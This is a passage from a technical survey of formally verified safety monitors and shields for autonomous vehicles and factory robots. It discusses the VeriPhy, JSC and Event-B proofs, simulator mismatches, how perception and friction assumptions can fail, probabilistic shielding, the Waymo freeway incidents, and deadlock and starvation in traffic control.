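The network could only brake, hold its speed (idle) or accelerate, while the model allowed any acceleration within limits. Prebet and colleagues therefore proved that a controller with these three actions refines the general one. This means that the general controller can do everything the three-action controller does, so the safety theorem applies to both.

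Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s with 25 metres between them, both brake at 5 m/s², and T is one second. If the follower idles, the two braking distances are equal, so the gap only has to cover the 20 metres the follower travels before it can brake, and idling passes. Accelerating at 3 m/s² needs 34.4 metres and fails. If the network gives accelerating a probability of 60%, idling 30% and braking 10%, VeriPhy rejects the acceleration and brakes, whereas JSC idles.

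Prebet and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each entry in the following table, each starting from a state within the invariant. The reward is the simulator's score for good driving, which favours speed and penalises crashes.

| Car ahead | Network alone | With VeriPhy | With JSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives normally | No crashes, reward 17.63 | No crashes, reward 16.72 | No crashes, reward 17.63 |
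| Makes an emergency stop | 996 crashes, reward 5.44 | No crashes, reward 16.47 | No crashes, reward 16.47 |

In normal traffic, JSC kept the network's full reward, while VeriPhy lost about 5% of it. JSC idled in 6.3% of time steps and VeriPhy never did, which fits the difference in their designs.

According to the proof, neither monitored version should crash, but neither experiment used the full method. The VeriPhy version was a Python program without VeriPhy's proof that the compiled code is correct. JSC normally also checks that the surroundings behave as the model assumes. The simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have disabled the shield in most states, so Prebet and colleagues checked only whether the current state was within the invariant. Even then, they had to relax the speed limits in the invariant because the simulator sometimes exceeded them.

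#### What verification found after 1,000 clean runs

The network crashed when following hard-braking cars because its training had included few of them. The simulator controls other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers devised to study congestion, and cars controlled this way seldom brake hard.

Prebet and colleagues trained a second network in more dangerous traffic. In each control round, a car ahead had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80% of the drives began in states from which the ego vehicle could stay safe. They also reduced the network from two layers of 256 neurons to two layers of 16, because verification time grows exponentially with network size. The new network drove 1,000 simulations behind a hard-braking car without a crash.

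NCubeV, the verification program they used, nevertheless found 11,059 regions of input space in which the network chose a forbidden action. The search took 1.9 hours. They started simulations from an example in each region, which led to 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 behind hard-braking cars. The first network had also completed 1,000 runs in normal traffic without a crash, but NCubeV found 14,917 unsafe regions, and 538 simulations started from them in normal traffic ended in crashes.

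A network can complete 1,000 runs without a crash and still have unsafe regions. Those runs show, at 95% confidence, only that the crash rate is below about 0.3% for the starting states that the researchers sampled. NCubeV searched every state covered by its specification, however unlikely, so the number of unsafe regions doesn't measure how often the car would crash. But braking would have prevented almost every crash that followed from those regions. A safety guarantee has to cover such states, so the second network still needs a monitor.

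#### Where the simulator and the model disagreed

Commands from the networks supplied with the challenge raised or lowered a target speed in steps of 5 m/s, and a simpler controller then adjusted the car's speed to match. If a car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" would lower the target to 15 m/s and the car would still accelerate. The proof relied on the written specification's requirement that "brake" slow any moving car, but with the supplied settings, a monitor's fallback command could have made the car go faster.

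Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct acceleration commands and trained their own networks. They warn that this setting expects only a minimum and a maximum acceleration. If a user supplies a list of three accelerations by mistake, the simulator uses the first two as the limits without reporting an error.

Some of the second network's crashes should have been impossible. In 181 cases in normal traffic and 40 behind hard-braking cars, the ego vehicle crashed even when the researchers made it brake fully from the start. The cause was the simulator's time step. Cars in the model move continuously, but highway-env uses Euler's method, which moves cars in small steps and treats their speed as constant during each one. If every step uses the speed at its start, a car braking from 30 m/s travels 1.5 metres too far at ten steps per second and 15 centimetres too far at a hundred.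 With shorter steps, the crashes under full braking disappeared, while almost all of those caused by the network remained.

Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env, as supplied, is not a reliable basis for training safe networks. They treated their model as correct throughout because the written specification supported it. They acknowledge that the error will not always be in the simulator, and that other projects may lack a specification to check against.

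### Two other entries

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues present a monitor that decides what to do by running a formal model during the drive. They wrote the model in Asmeta, a set of tools for systems described by "if condition, then update" rules. One rule brakes the car when the gap is no longer than the RSS distance. Another speeds it up when the gap is much longer, and a third moves it to the right on a three-lane road if the lane on that side is free.

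A model checker, which automatically searches a model for violations, confirmed three properties of the single-lane version: the monitor brakes when the gap is too short, accelerates when it is long enough, and otherwise leaves the network's action unchanged. These properties show that the monitor follows its rules, but not that the rules prevent collisions. The model takes the cars' positions as inputs and does not calculate how the cars move, so the safety argument depends entirely on RSS.

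Bombarda and colleagues counted 210 crashes in 400 runs without the monitor and one in 800 runs with it. This comparison somewhat overstates the monitor's benefit, because 200 of the 210 crashes came from a network that the organisers had trained to crash and that crashed in every unmonitored run. The ordinary network crashed in 10 of its 200 unmonitored runs, all on the three-lane road, and in none of its 400 monitored runs.

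The only crash with the monitor running involved the deliberately dangerous network, which made one decision per second. The simulator reported only the four nearest vehicles ahead, so the car did not detect the one in its own lane until it overtook a vehicle in another lane. With two decisions per second, there were no crashes in 100 runs, but the blind spot remained. The monitor also switches off when it detects no vehicle ahead within its range of up to 200 metres, although Bombarda and colleagues note that the safe distance can exceed this range.

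Their most cautious rule calculated the safe distance as if the ego vehicle were at top speed and the car ahead were standing still. With the ordinary network in a single lane, this rule cut the average distance covered in 100 seconds from 970 metres to 80. The monitor braked until the car ahead was out of range and then switched off. The network, which tended to slow down on an empty road, then brought the car to a stop. With the normal RSS distance and the rule for speeding up, the car covered 1,440 metres, but the monitor changed 40% of the network's actions, so it was doing much of the planning itself. Each decision took roughly 30 milliseconds, including the time to send a web request to the program running the model.

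The shield in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* (Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) works more like JSC. The network ranks its actions, and a model checker examines them in that order. For each one, the checker starts from the current traffic and searches for a way the action could break a safety rule before the next cycle. The car executes the first action for which the search finds no violation. Searching only one cycle ahead keeps the calculation short.

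Such a short search is enough if the rule is an inductive invariant, but the rule Tran and colleagues chose is not. It requires the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, to stay at or above two seconds. Two cars travelling at 30 m/s and 10 metres apart satisfy it because the gap is not closing. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard one second later, they collide less than a second after the follower starts braking. Tran and colleagues report that the shield effectively prevented collisions on one-lane and three-lane roads, with a minor loss of efficiency. These results are evidence about the traffic they simulated, and the two-second rule does not guarantee similar results in other traffic.

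### Proofs that reach the machine code

A monitor can still fail if its program does not compute the proved formula. *Slow Down, Move Over* translates dL programs to Python and proves that the Python program can reach only states that the original could reach. The proof treats Python's numbers as exact real numbers, but computers round them. When a gap is almost exactly the safe distance, a rounding error could make the monitor accept an unsafe action.

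The full version of VeriPhy removes this weakness. It generates a chain of machine-checked proofs from the dL model down to the machine code, and its arithmetic accounts for rounding. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a simulated car that follows a route of straight lines and arcs. Earlier work had tried VeriPhy only on a slow robot moving in a straight line.

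They proved that whenever the car is within a set tolerance of a waypoint, its speed is within the limits for that point. The invariant also keeps the car inside a narrow band around its route, so avoiding collisions depends on the route planner choosing a band clear of obstacles. A second theorem, about progress, shows that as long as the car is moving and has not passed the waypoint, some permitted sequence of accelerations will bring it there.

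Proving safety took 279 user interventions and proving progress took 589, mainly to supply invariants and simplify formulas for the prover. This work is necessary only once per model, and the controllers that drove the car did not need a proof. Quantities such as the tolerance and the reaction time remain symbols in the proof, so engineers can change their values without redoing it.

VeriPhy's monitor contains two tests. One checks each decision, as described above, and orders braking if the decision fails. The other compares sensor readings with the equations of motion. If this test fails, the car no longer moves as the model predicts, so the monitor still brakes but the theorem no longer guarantees that braking is safe. In simulation, Bohrer and colleagues found that more aggressive controllers broke the model's assumptions more often, so there was a trade-off between performance and satisfying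 the assumptions of the proof.

### Adding detail step by step in Event-B

A dL proof usually begins with a complete model of control and motion, whereas an Event-B proof begins with a very simple one. Each more detailed version may then do only what the previous one allowed. Kobayashi and colleagues built their Simplex monitor for goal-aware RSS this way. Their model of the last manoeuvre, stopping at a target on the hard shoulder, has three levels:

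1. The whole controller is a single event that gives the car a new position and speed in each cycle. The event may choose any values that are physically possible and leave enough room to stop before the target. How the controller finds them is left open.
2. Four events replace the single one. They cover the cases in which the planner keeps control, the fallback keeps control, or either hands over to the other. This level contains the condition for switching.
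3. The fallback acquires its exact behaviour, which is to hold its speed for a calculated time and then brake.

The engineers mainly have to prove that each new event preserves the invariants and that its conditions are at least as strict as those of the event it replaces. At the third level, for example, the event for holding speed no longer directly checks that the car can still stop, so Kobayashi and colleagues had to prove that holding speed for the calculated time always leaves enough room to stop.

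Working in stages kept each proof manageable, but every proof had to be completed by hand because the automatic provers in Rodin, the main Event-B tool, handled real numbers poorly. The final level is still a model and would need further refinement to become a program. dL handles continuous motion more directly because it has differential equations and rules for reasoning about them, whereas this Event-B model calculates the car's position and speed only once per cycle.

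### Comparing Autoware with a proved model

Autoware, an open-source driving system for research and real vehicles, is far too large to prove correct as a whole. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) examines the component that turns a planned trajectory into steering and acceleration commands.

Ishii adapted the model from Bohrer and colleagues and proved its safety and progress again in a newer version of KeYmaera X. These proofs do not include any of Autoware's code, so Ishii recorded simulated drives and checked afterwards whether each step satisfied the model's conditions. Autoware attempted 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, both in a simple simulator and in AWSIM, which has a more detailed physics engine.

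A script divided the recordings into more than 4,500 overlapping windows. Each window ran from some point in a drive until the car reached or missed the waypoint it was then aiming for. The table gives the results for a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

| Result for each window | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Start did not satisfy the model's initial conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
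| All conditions held, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| A condition failed, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A condition failed, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| All conditions held, waypoint missed | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row held for every tolerance Ishii tried. They are good evidence that the conditions predict success, but they don't follow from the progress theorem, which guarantees that some permitted sequence of accelerations reaches the waypoint, not that Autoware will choose it.

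Ishii reports an accuracy of about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. These are the tolerances at which the model and Autoware agreed best, rather than proved limits on Autoware's error. Even with a tolerance of 0.2 metres, the car missed the waypoint in at least 5.7% of windows in the simple simulator and 10.3% in AWSIM. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the share of windows in which all conditions held and the car reached the waypoint fell to 64% and 44%, respectively. Looser tolerances reduced misses, but the drives violated the model's conditions more often.

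The results also leave out 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM because planning or control failures prevented any recording. The check runs after the drive, so it cannot stop a bad command. Ishii considers it fast enough to run during the drive but has not yet used it to override Autoware.

### A monitor written as a theorem prover's own program

Lean 4 is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so theorems can be about the actual code of a monitor written in it. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, built such a monitor for factory robots that work beside people. Because there is no separate model, nobody has to prove that the program matches one.

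The monitor receives the distance between the person and the robot, the robot's speed, the force between them, and any emergency signal. It compares these with fixed thresholds and assigns one of four risk levels, each with its own action:

| Risk | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Person far away | Continue |
| Warning | Person fairly close, or robot too fast | Slow down |
| Danger | Person very close, or force too high | Protective stop |
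| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved three main theorems about this program. First, the chosen action is always one that the safety policy permits for the current risk. Second, the robot continues at normal speed only if the risk level is "safe". Third, the monitor never intervenes more severely than the policy requires. The third theorem is unusual because most proofs about monitors would still hold if the monitor stopped the machine unnecessarily.

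Lean also checked the monitor's response in seven example situations, such as excessive force while the person was at a safe distance. As of 2026, Rashid had not connected the monitor to a robot or to live sensors. Users also have to trust the Lean compiler, whereas VeriPhy's proofs extend to the machine code.

The theorems are much easier to prove than those about cars because the monitor contains no equations of motion. It compares the distance to the person with a stopping threshold, which Rashid leaves to whoever installs the robot. If the robot needs half a metre to stop and the installer sets the threshold at 30 centimetres, every theorem still holds, but the robot can hit the person. Proving that the threshold is long enough would require a model of the robot's motion and brakes, like the dL models for cars.

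## When the assumptions of the proof are false

The proofs so far assumed that measurements are accurate, that the brakes deliver at least b and, in traffic, that drivers keep within agreed limits. If one of these assumptions is false, the theorem is still correct but doesn't apply to the car, and the step of the induction that used the assumption shows what can go wrong.

The proof for each cycle assumes the invariant, which is that the car has room to stop. Once the car lacks that room, the induction cannot continue, and the guarantee is lost until the invariant is true again, for example because the car has stopped without hitting anything.

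### Objects the sensors miss

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs 28.1 metres to stop. Its perception software reports 60 metres of clear road but has missed a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. The invariant g ≥ B(v) holds for the reported gap, so the monitor lets the planner hold its speed. The monitor is working exactly as its designers proved it would, even though the invariant is false for the real gap.

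If the software detects the pedestrian a moment later, the gap in the monitor's data drops by 40 metres in one cycle. The proof that a cycle preserves the invariant doesn't cover this drop, because it assumes g' = g − δ, where g is the gap and δ is only 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second. The monitor orders full braking, but the car still hits the pedestrian at about 8 m/s.

If the measured distance is never wrong by more than e metres, the monitor can subtract e from it before each test, and the proof works again for the real gap. But somebody has to find such an e. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a study of RSS supported by Intel, then Mobileye's owner, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out that any series of readings could, with some probability, be wildly inaccurate. Taking more readings lowers that probability, but a car must react so quickly that they doubt it could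 take enough to reach a target such as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Subtracting e also doesn't protect a pedestrian who is missing from the list of objects.

Even published research data contains perception errors. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed the Waymo Open Motion data set, a collection of recorded traffic, and found scenes in which detected vehicles overlapped. Researchers can spot that error because two vehicles cannot occupy the same place, but a vehicle the sensors missed leaves no such contradiction in the data.

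### Space the sensors cannot see

A monitor can avoid some of these failures by counting road as clear only if the sensors have shown it to be clear. It then treats the space behind a lorry or a parked car as possibly occupied. The induction still works, but the car has to drive more slowly.

The cost is high on a street lined with parked cars. Suppose a child could step out from between them, one metre to the side of the ego vehicle's path. The car responds after 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². If the child steps out far ahead, the car can stop. If the child steps out just in front, the car has passed before the child reaches its path. No dangerous distance remains between these cases only if the car, at its current speed, would cover its whole stopping distance in less time than the child needs for that metre:

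0.3 + v/12 ≤ 1/u, where u is the child's speed.

The car may drive at no more than 2.4 m/s (about 9 km/h) if a child is running at 2 m/s, or 8.4 m/s (30 km/h) if the child is walking at 1 m/s. Both limits would be lower if the calculation included the car's length.

The result therefore depends heavily on an assumption about someone the car cannot see. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) discusses the same problem, including what maximum speed a car should assume for a pedestrian behind a moving truck. Koopman and colleagues warn that assuming every parked car hides a child would mean "gridlock 24 hours a day".

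One proposal is to let the assumption about children running into the road depend on context, as human drivers do. The estimated chance of a child running out would be low in the middle of the night, higher when children are nearby, and very high after a ball rolls into the street. A car could start with a limit of, say, 20 km/h in many conditions, and drive faster in specific situations once engineers had validated them. This is sensible, but at night the car would drive too fast to avoid a child who did run out, so the proof would no longer guarantee that this collision can't happen.

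### Less grip than the model assumes

On ice that allows only 1 m/s² of braking, the car travelling at 15 m/s needs 112.5 metres to stop instead of 28.1. If it has 30 metres of clear road and the monitor still uses 4 m/s², the invariant appears to be true, so the monitor lets the car continue. By the monitor's calculation, the car would cover 13 metres in the first second of braking and slow to 11 m/s. It actually covers 14.5 metres and slows only to 14 m/s.

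The fallback fails here. The proof assumed that full braking reduces the stopping distance by as much as the car travels. In the first second, the stopping distance the monitor calculates, B(v), falls by only 3.6 metres, while the car uses up 14.5 metres of clear road. The car reaches the end of the clear road at 12.8 m/s, having barely slowed. A stored fallback trajectory, which protects a car when a new plan is late, would not help either if the monitor had calculated it for braking at 4 m/s².

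Ice is an extreme case, but Koopman and colleagues list many other influences on braking, including hot or wet brakes, worn tyres, hills and bends. If the coefficient of friction is 0.1, a car on a 10% downhill slope cannot slow down, because gravity cancels the whole braking force. On a bend, the tyres must turn the car as well as slow it. With 4 m/s² of grip in total, a car rounding a bend with a 75-metre radius at 15 m/s uses 3 m/s² to turn, leaving about 2.6 m/s² for braking at first.

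Koopman and colleagues calculated how the RSS distance changes with the road surface. They assumed that both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the follower responds in half a second, and the leader may brake at up to 9.8 m/s².

| Braking the follower can count on | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 5.9 m/s² | 40.5 m |
| 2.9 m/s² | 100.1 m |
| 1.0 m/s² | 338.2 m |
| 0.5 m/s² | 695.3 m |

A monitor that always used the values in the last row would be safe in all these conditions, but nobody would tolerate such large gaps on a dry summer road.

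Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operational design domain, the conditions its developers designed it for, into many small regions. One might be flat, dry motorway, and another icy hills. Within each region, engineers can prove safety for the worst braking the region allows and check the result on a test track, but the car may still select the wrong region.

A change of region needs its own proof, because the invariant for dry road does not imply the one for ice. With 28.1 metres of clear road, the car may drive at 15 m/s on a dry surface where it can brake at 4 m/s², but only at 7.5 m/s on ice where it can brake at 1 m/s², so it has to slow down before it reaches the ice. Koopman and colleagues suggest switching regions in advance, for example before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing. That doesn't help when the surface changes without warning, such as when spilled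 cargo covers the road.

The RSS formula can also fail when the follower has better grip than the leader. If the leader is on ice and the follower is on dry road, the follower can brake harder, and the cars can collide as in the example of the overloaded lorry. Koopman and colleagues found this problem in 2019 and added a second calculation for the smallest separation during braking.

### Drivers outside the assumed limits

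Hasuo writes that nobody can ensure future safety without assumptions about how other vehicles behave. The RSS proof fails if the leader brakes harder than c, because the leader's stopping point then moves back towards the follower. Most cars cannot brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², according to Koopman and colleagues, but better tyres or brakes can raise the limit, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops almost at once.

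The leader can also change. If a car cuts in 40 metres ahead of a follower that needs 83.2 metres, the gap falls below the safe distance without anybody braking. If the leader swerves to avoid a stationary car, that car becomes the new leader, and it needs no distance to stop. Reserved spaces avoid this second problem because they treat the vehicle ahead as able to stop instantly.

Recordings of ordinary traffic show that drivers often keep less than the safe distance:

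- *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that drivers in a German recording were too close about 8% of the time, assuming a reaction time of one second. In both German and Chinese recordings, roughly every fourth lane change left too little room for the vehicle behind.
- *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* examined more than 14 million data points and found that just over half of drivers kept the safe distance strictly. Most of the others deviated only slightly.

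The 8% is a share of time and the other figure is a share of drivers, so the two do not conflict. They are strong evidence against the premise of the "utopia" theorem, that every driver follows the rules. The weaker theorem, that a compliant car will not run into the one ahead, can still hold when the compliant car is being tailgated. Checking its assumption about braking requires evidence of how often the car ahead brakes harder than c, which neither result provides.

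In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) measured braking in almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen. They followed the method of IEEE 2846, under which designers assume "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, and took the largest value they observed for each quantity as its limit. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the leader never braked harder than 2.01 m/s².

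Setting c to 2.01 m/s² would be dangerous. At the local speed limit of 50 km/h, a leader that brakes at 2.01 m/s² travels 48 metres before it stops, whereas one that brakes at 8 m/s² travels 12 metres. A follower that assumed the lower value could be 36 metres too close. Even if the next case comes from the same mix of traffic, there is a 1 in 329 chance that it exceeds all the previous ones, and three hours on one campus may contain no emergency stop. The largest value observed so far is never a true upper limit, though the method can be useful with far more data from many places.

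### Checking assumptions during the drive

A second monitor can check whether the assumptions hold. VeriPhy does this by comparing the car's motion with the model's equations. Fremont and colleagues describe the wider task of detecting when a car is about to leave its operational design domain. In one approach, called introspective environment modelling, a program uses the car's design and models of its sensors to derive conditions that guarantee safety. It expresses them in terms of sensor readings so that the car can test them as it drives.

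Fremont and colleagues consider the main difficulties to be building good sensor models and keeping the rate of false alarms low. A strict test can raise many alarms. In the highway challenge, for example, the simulator departed from the proved model in most states. If the car leaves its domain, Fremont and colleagues suggest that it either perform a "minimal risk maneuver", which may mean abandoning the journey, or call on a human supervisor.

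A warning helps only if it comes while the fallback still works. On the icy road, a monitor that compares expected and actual speeds will detect the difference within a second of hard braking, but by then the car no longer has room to stop. Koopman and colleagues propose that cars occasionally brake to measure the available grip, although they acknowledge that such tests would have drawbacks.

### Steps that hold only with high probability

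If engineers can never be certain about perception or friction, they may still be able to show that each step of the induction holds with probability at least 1 − p. The probability that at least one of n steps fails is then at most np, whether or not the failures are independent. A monitor that runs ten cycles a second goes through 36,000 steps in an hour, so if p is 10⁻⁹, the probability of a failed step in that hour is at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁵.

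This bound, 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, is 36,000 times the target of 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour. To meet the target with this bound alone, p would have to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Showing by driving that p is this low would take the same 90 billion miles that proofs were meant to avoid.

The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because most failed steps do not end in a crash. A missed pedestrian matters only if the car is heading towards them. Failures also tend to cluster. If each one lasts 20 cycles, perhaps because a pedestrian in dark clothes stays undetected for two seconds, the same p gives at most 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ separate failures an hour. But each would be more dangerous than a single bad reading, because the next cycle would not correct it.

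#### Conformal shielding

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, built a shield that takes perception errors into account. Its perception network produces a set of possible states instead of a single estimate:

1. Engineers run the network on images for which they know the true state, and record how much probability it gives that state.
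2. They choose a threshold that the true state passes in a chosen share of the images, such as 99%.
3. For each new image, the network's output is every state that passes the threshold.
4. The shield permits an action only if it would be safe in all of those states.

This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees that the set contains the true state with the chosen probability if the new images are exchangeable with the earlier ones. Exchangeable means roughly that the images come from the same source and their order does not matter.

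The test used a simulated wheeled robot to stand in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. The network had to choose between 15 combinations of position and heading, and the robot could go left, right or straight on. A model checker calculated the chance of failure over up to 30 steps. Conformal shielding generally made failure less likely than an ordinary shield, which used a single estimate. Raising the required probability from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced failures further, but the sets grew, and the shield more often found no action that was safe in every state. In some settings, the robot also completed more runs at 95% than with the ordinary shield, but it completed fewer at the higher levels.

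The result is much weaker than a guarantee for the whole run. Scarbro and colleagues took their calibration images from random positions on the taxiway, but a shielded robot visits some positions much more often than others, so the images it sees are not exchangeable with the calibration images. They suggest repeatedly collecting new images while the shield is running, but leave this and a proof of safety under imperfect perception to future work.

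The percentages would also be far too low for a car. At 99% and ten images a second, the set would miss the true state once every ten seconds on average. The guarantee is an average over all images, so a network could satisfy it and still miss every pedestrian at night if such images made up less than 1% of the total.

Scarbro and colleagues do prove a bound for a shield with perfect perception. Suppose that after every permitted action, some way of continuing keeps the risk of failure over a fixed look-ahead to at most λ. If the system starts in a safe state and always has a permitted action, the chance of failure within n steps is at most

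1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 10⁻⁹ and 36,000 steps, this bound is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, the same as before. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value in the taxiway test, the bound is 96% after 30 steps, which makes it almost uninformative.

#### What a probabilistic shield has to give up

A shield that allows no risk can both guarantee that every planner is safe and avoid interfering with planners that are already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this is not always possible once some risk is allowed. For any permitted risk strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a model with only five states in which no shield achieves both.

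Their example for a limit of 50% translates easily to driving. Suppose a car may crash with a probability of at most 50%, and it is equally likely to face situation A or situation B. In each situation, one action is safe and the other always causes a crash. A planner that takes the dangerous action in only one of the situations, whether A or B, crashes half the time and so stays within the limit, but a planner that takes it in both always crashes.

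When the car is in situation A, the shield has no information about what the planner would have done in B. If it blocks the dangerous action in A, it interferes with the first planner, which was within the limit. If it blocks the action only in B, it interferes with the second planner. If it blocks neither, the third planner always crashes.

Heck and colleagues therefore describe three compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes that the planner would have taken the worst actions elsewhere. It is safe, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a shield that allows only the safest actions. An optimistic shield assumes that the planner would have taken the best actions elsewhere, so it never blocks a planner that respects the limit, but it can let other planners exceed the limit. A third kind of shield fixes in advance which risks to allow, for instance in A but not in B. It is safe,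 but would become unsafe if it allowed any more planners.

Existing probabilistic shields often compare an action's risk only with that of the safest available action, and don't count risks the planner has already taken. Heck and colleagues give an example with an unavoidable 10% risk, in which two further actions each add a risk of 10%. Such a shield can permit both, which raises the total risk to 27.1%. An inductive invariant such as having room to stop avoids this problem because the monitor can check it from the present state alone. A monitor with a risk budget must also track how much risk the car has already taken.

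### Faults that the planner and monitor share

A monitor reduces risk most when it fails independently of the planner. If the planner and the monitor each fail to respond to an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. But if both use the same list of objects, a pedestrian missing from that list causes both to fail, and the combined rate may be no better than once in 10,000.

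The usual reply is to give the car more than one way of sensing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for several sensing subsystems whose errors are largely independent. Engineers can then test each subsystem separately against a modest target, which takes far less data than testing the whole system against a very strict one. The argument is sound as long as the errors really are largely independent. For example, darkness alone should not make both cameras and radar fail, because radar does not depend on light.

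However, the benefit mostly disappears if even a small share of misses have a common cause. Suppose 1% of each subsystem's misses come from conditions that affect both, such as heavy snow or a crash that knocks the sensors out of position. Both then miss an obstacle about once in a million encounters, 100 times as often as the figure obtained by multiplying their miss rates. To use the lower figure, a developer would have to show that common causes are extremely rare, which is about as hard as testing the whole system.

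Koopman and colleagues mention detailed maps as another safeguard against sensors that fail together. A map can show where walls and junctions should be, but not where pedestrians are. Because a map can be out of date, they would use it to adjust the car's estimate of the situation rather than treat it as fact.

### Omissions from the contract

A contract can also be incomplete. Even if its assumptions are true and the car meets every guarantee, the result can be unacceptable because the contract omits a relevant requirement. Better sensors or larger margins will not correct this, and a monitor that checks the assumptions will not detect it.

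A contract about collisions would not cover the kind of harm seen in a recent case. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways, even for tests. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

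A monitor that guaranteed only that the car would not collide with anything would have recorded no violation in any of these incidents. A car can drive through closed lanes with plenty of room to stop at every moment and still endanger workers who expect no traffic there.

Waymo has not published a formal contract for its cars, and it says that its onboard checks cover traffic laws as well as collisions. The incidents are therefore not evidence that it relies on a narrower contract. The reports also do not establish what went wrong inside the cars. The software may have failed to recognise the closure, which would be a perception fault, or recognised it but had no suitable rule, which would be an omission. California's condition for lifting the restriction covers both, since Waymo must show that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely.

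Such faults can be hard to fix even after they are known. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective measures, but the department said Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The recalls concerned closed freeway lanes and cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

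The missing rules are easy to add to a contract. In the scheme of Bozga and Sifakis, a closure would be one more point beyond which a car's reserved space may not extend, and the existing induction would show that the car always stops before it. A police signal could set the limit at the car's current position until the officer waves the car on. But each new rule makes the guarantee depend on another assumption about perception, such as that the car recognises cones in any arrangement or can tell an officer's signal from a pedestrian's wave.

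## Needless interventions, blocked traffic and missed goals

*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh et al., 2020) points out that a car can satisfy its safety contract by never moving, so engineers have to prove separately that it makes progress. They also need to know how often the monitor intervenes needlessly and whether its fallback leaves the car in an acceptable place.

### Some car always moves

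Bozga and Sifakis add a condition to each of their two contracts, one for the cars and one for the Runtime that assigns reserved spaces. Both conditions use a length f_min, the shortest reserved space that lets a stationary car set off:

- A car whose reserved space is at least f_min must be moving at the end of the cycle.
- If all the cars are standing still, the Runtime must give at least one of them a reserved space of f_min or more.

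If both conditions hold, the control policy is non-blocking: at least one car moves during every cycle, although all the cars can be at rest at the same moment. To prove this, suppose all the cars stop in the same cycle. The Runtime then grants one of them at least f_min, and that car moves in the next cycle.

For the example controller, f_min is 2.17 metres. Bozga and Sifakis state that the controller meets the first condition with this value, but they prove this only for a car at rest. A car rolling at 3.2 m/s with 3.6 metres left has more than f_min and may still stop. The theorem still holds because its proof uses the condition only when every car is stationary.

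The Runtime's condition is harder to meet, and obeying traffic rules is not enough. Bozga and Sifakis give the example of a full roundabout, where the cars inside block one another and everyone else waits to enter. This is a deadlock, in which each car in a circle waits for the next. *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018) describes a different kind of deadlock at junctions where cars book their passage. The booking system may confirm the second car in a queue but not the first, whose route conflicts with the second's. The first car is then not allowed to enter, and the second cannot get past it. Reserved spaces avoid this deadlock because they never extend beyond the car ahead.

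The Runtime can prevent the deadlock in the roundabout by limiting the number of cars on each loop of road. One car can block a junction, and a stretch of road of length ℓ is full when it holds ℓ/f_min cars, rounded down. The smallest number of cars that can block a loop is therefore

number of junctions + the sum of ⌊ℓ/f_min⌋ over the stretches between them.

With one car fewer than it takes to block the loop, either a junction is empty or some stretch has a gap of at least f_min, so a car can move. For example, a city block might have four junctions and four one-way streets, each 50 metres long. For cars 4.5 metres long, f_min is about 6.7 metres, so seven cars fit in each street. The loop can block with 32 cars, counting one at each junction, so the Runtime must admit no more than 31.

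### One car can wait forever

The theorem's guarantee applies to the traffic as a whole, not to each car. Suppose two one-way roads cross at a junction that admits one car at a time, and northbound cars always have priority. If an eastbound car arrives when there is a long northbound queue, another northbound car goes first each time the junction clears. Some car is always moving, but the eastbound car waits for as long as the queue lasts, and forever if the queue never ends. Computer scientists call this starvation.

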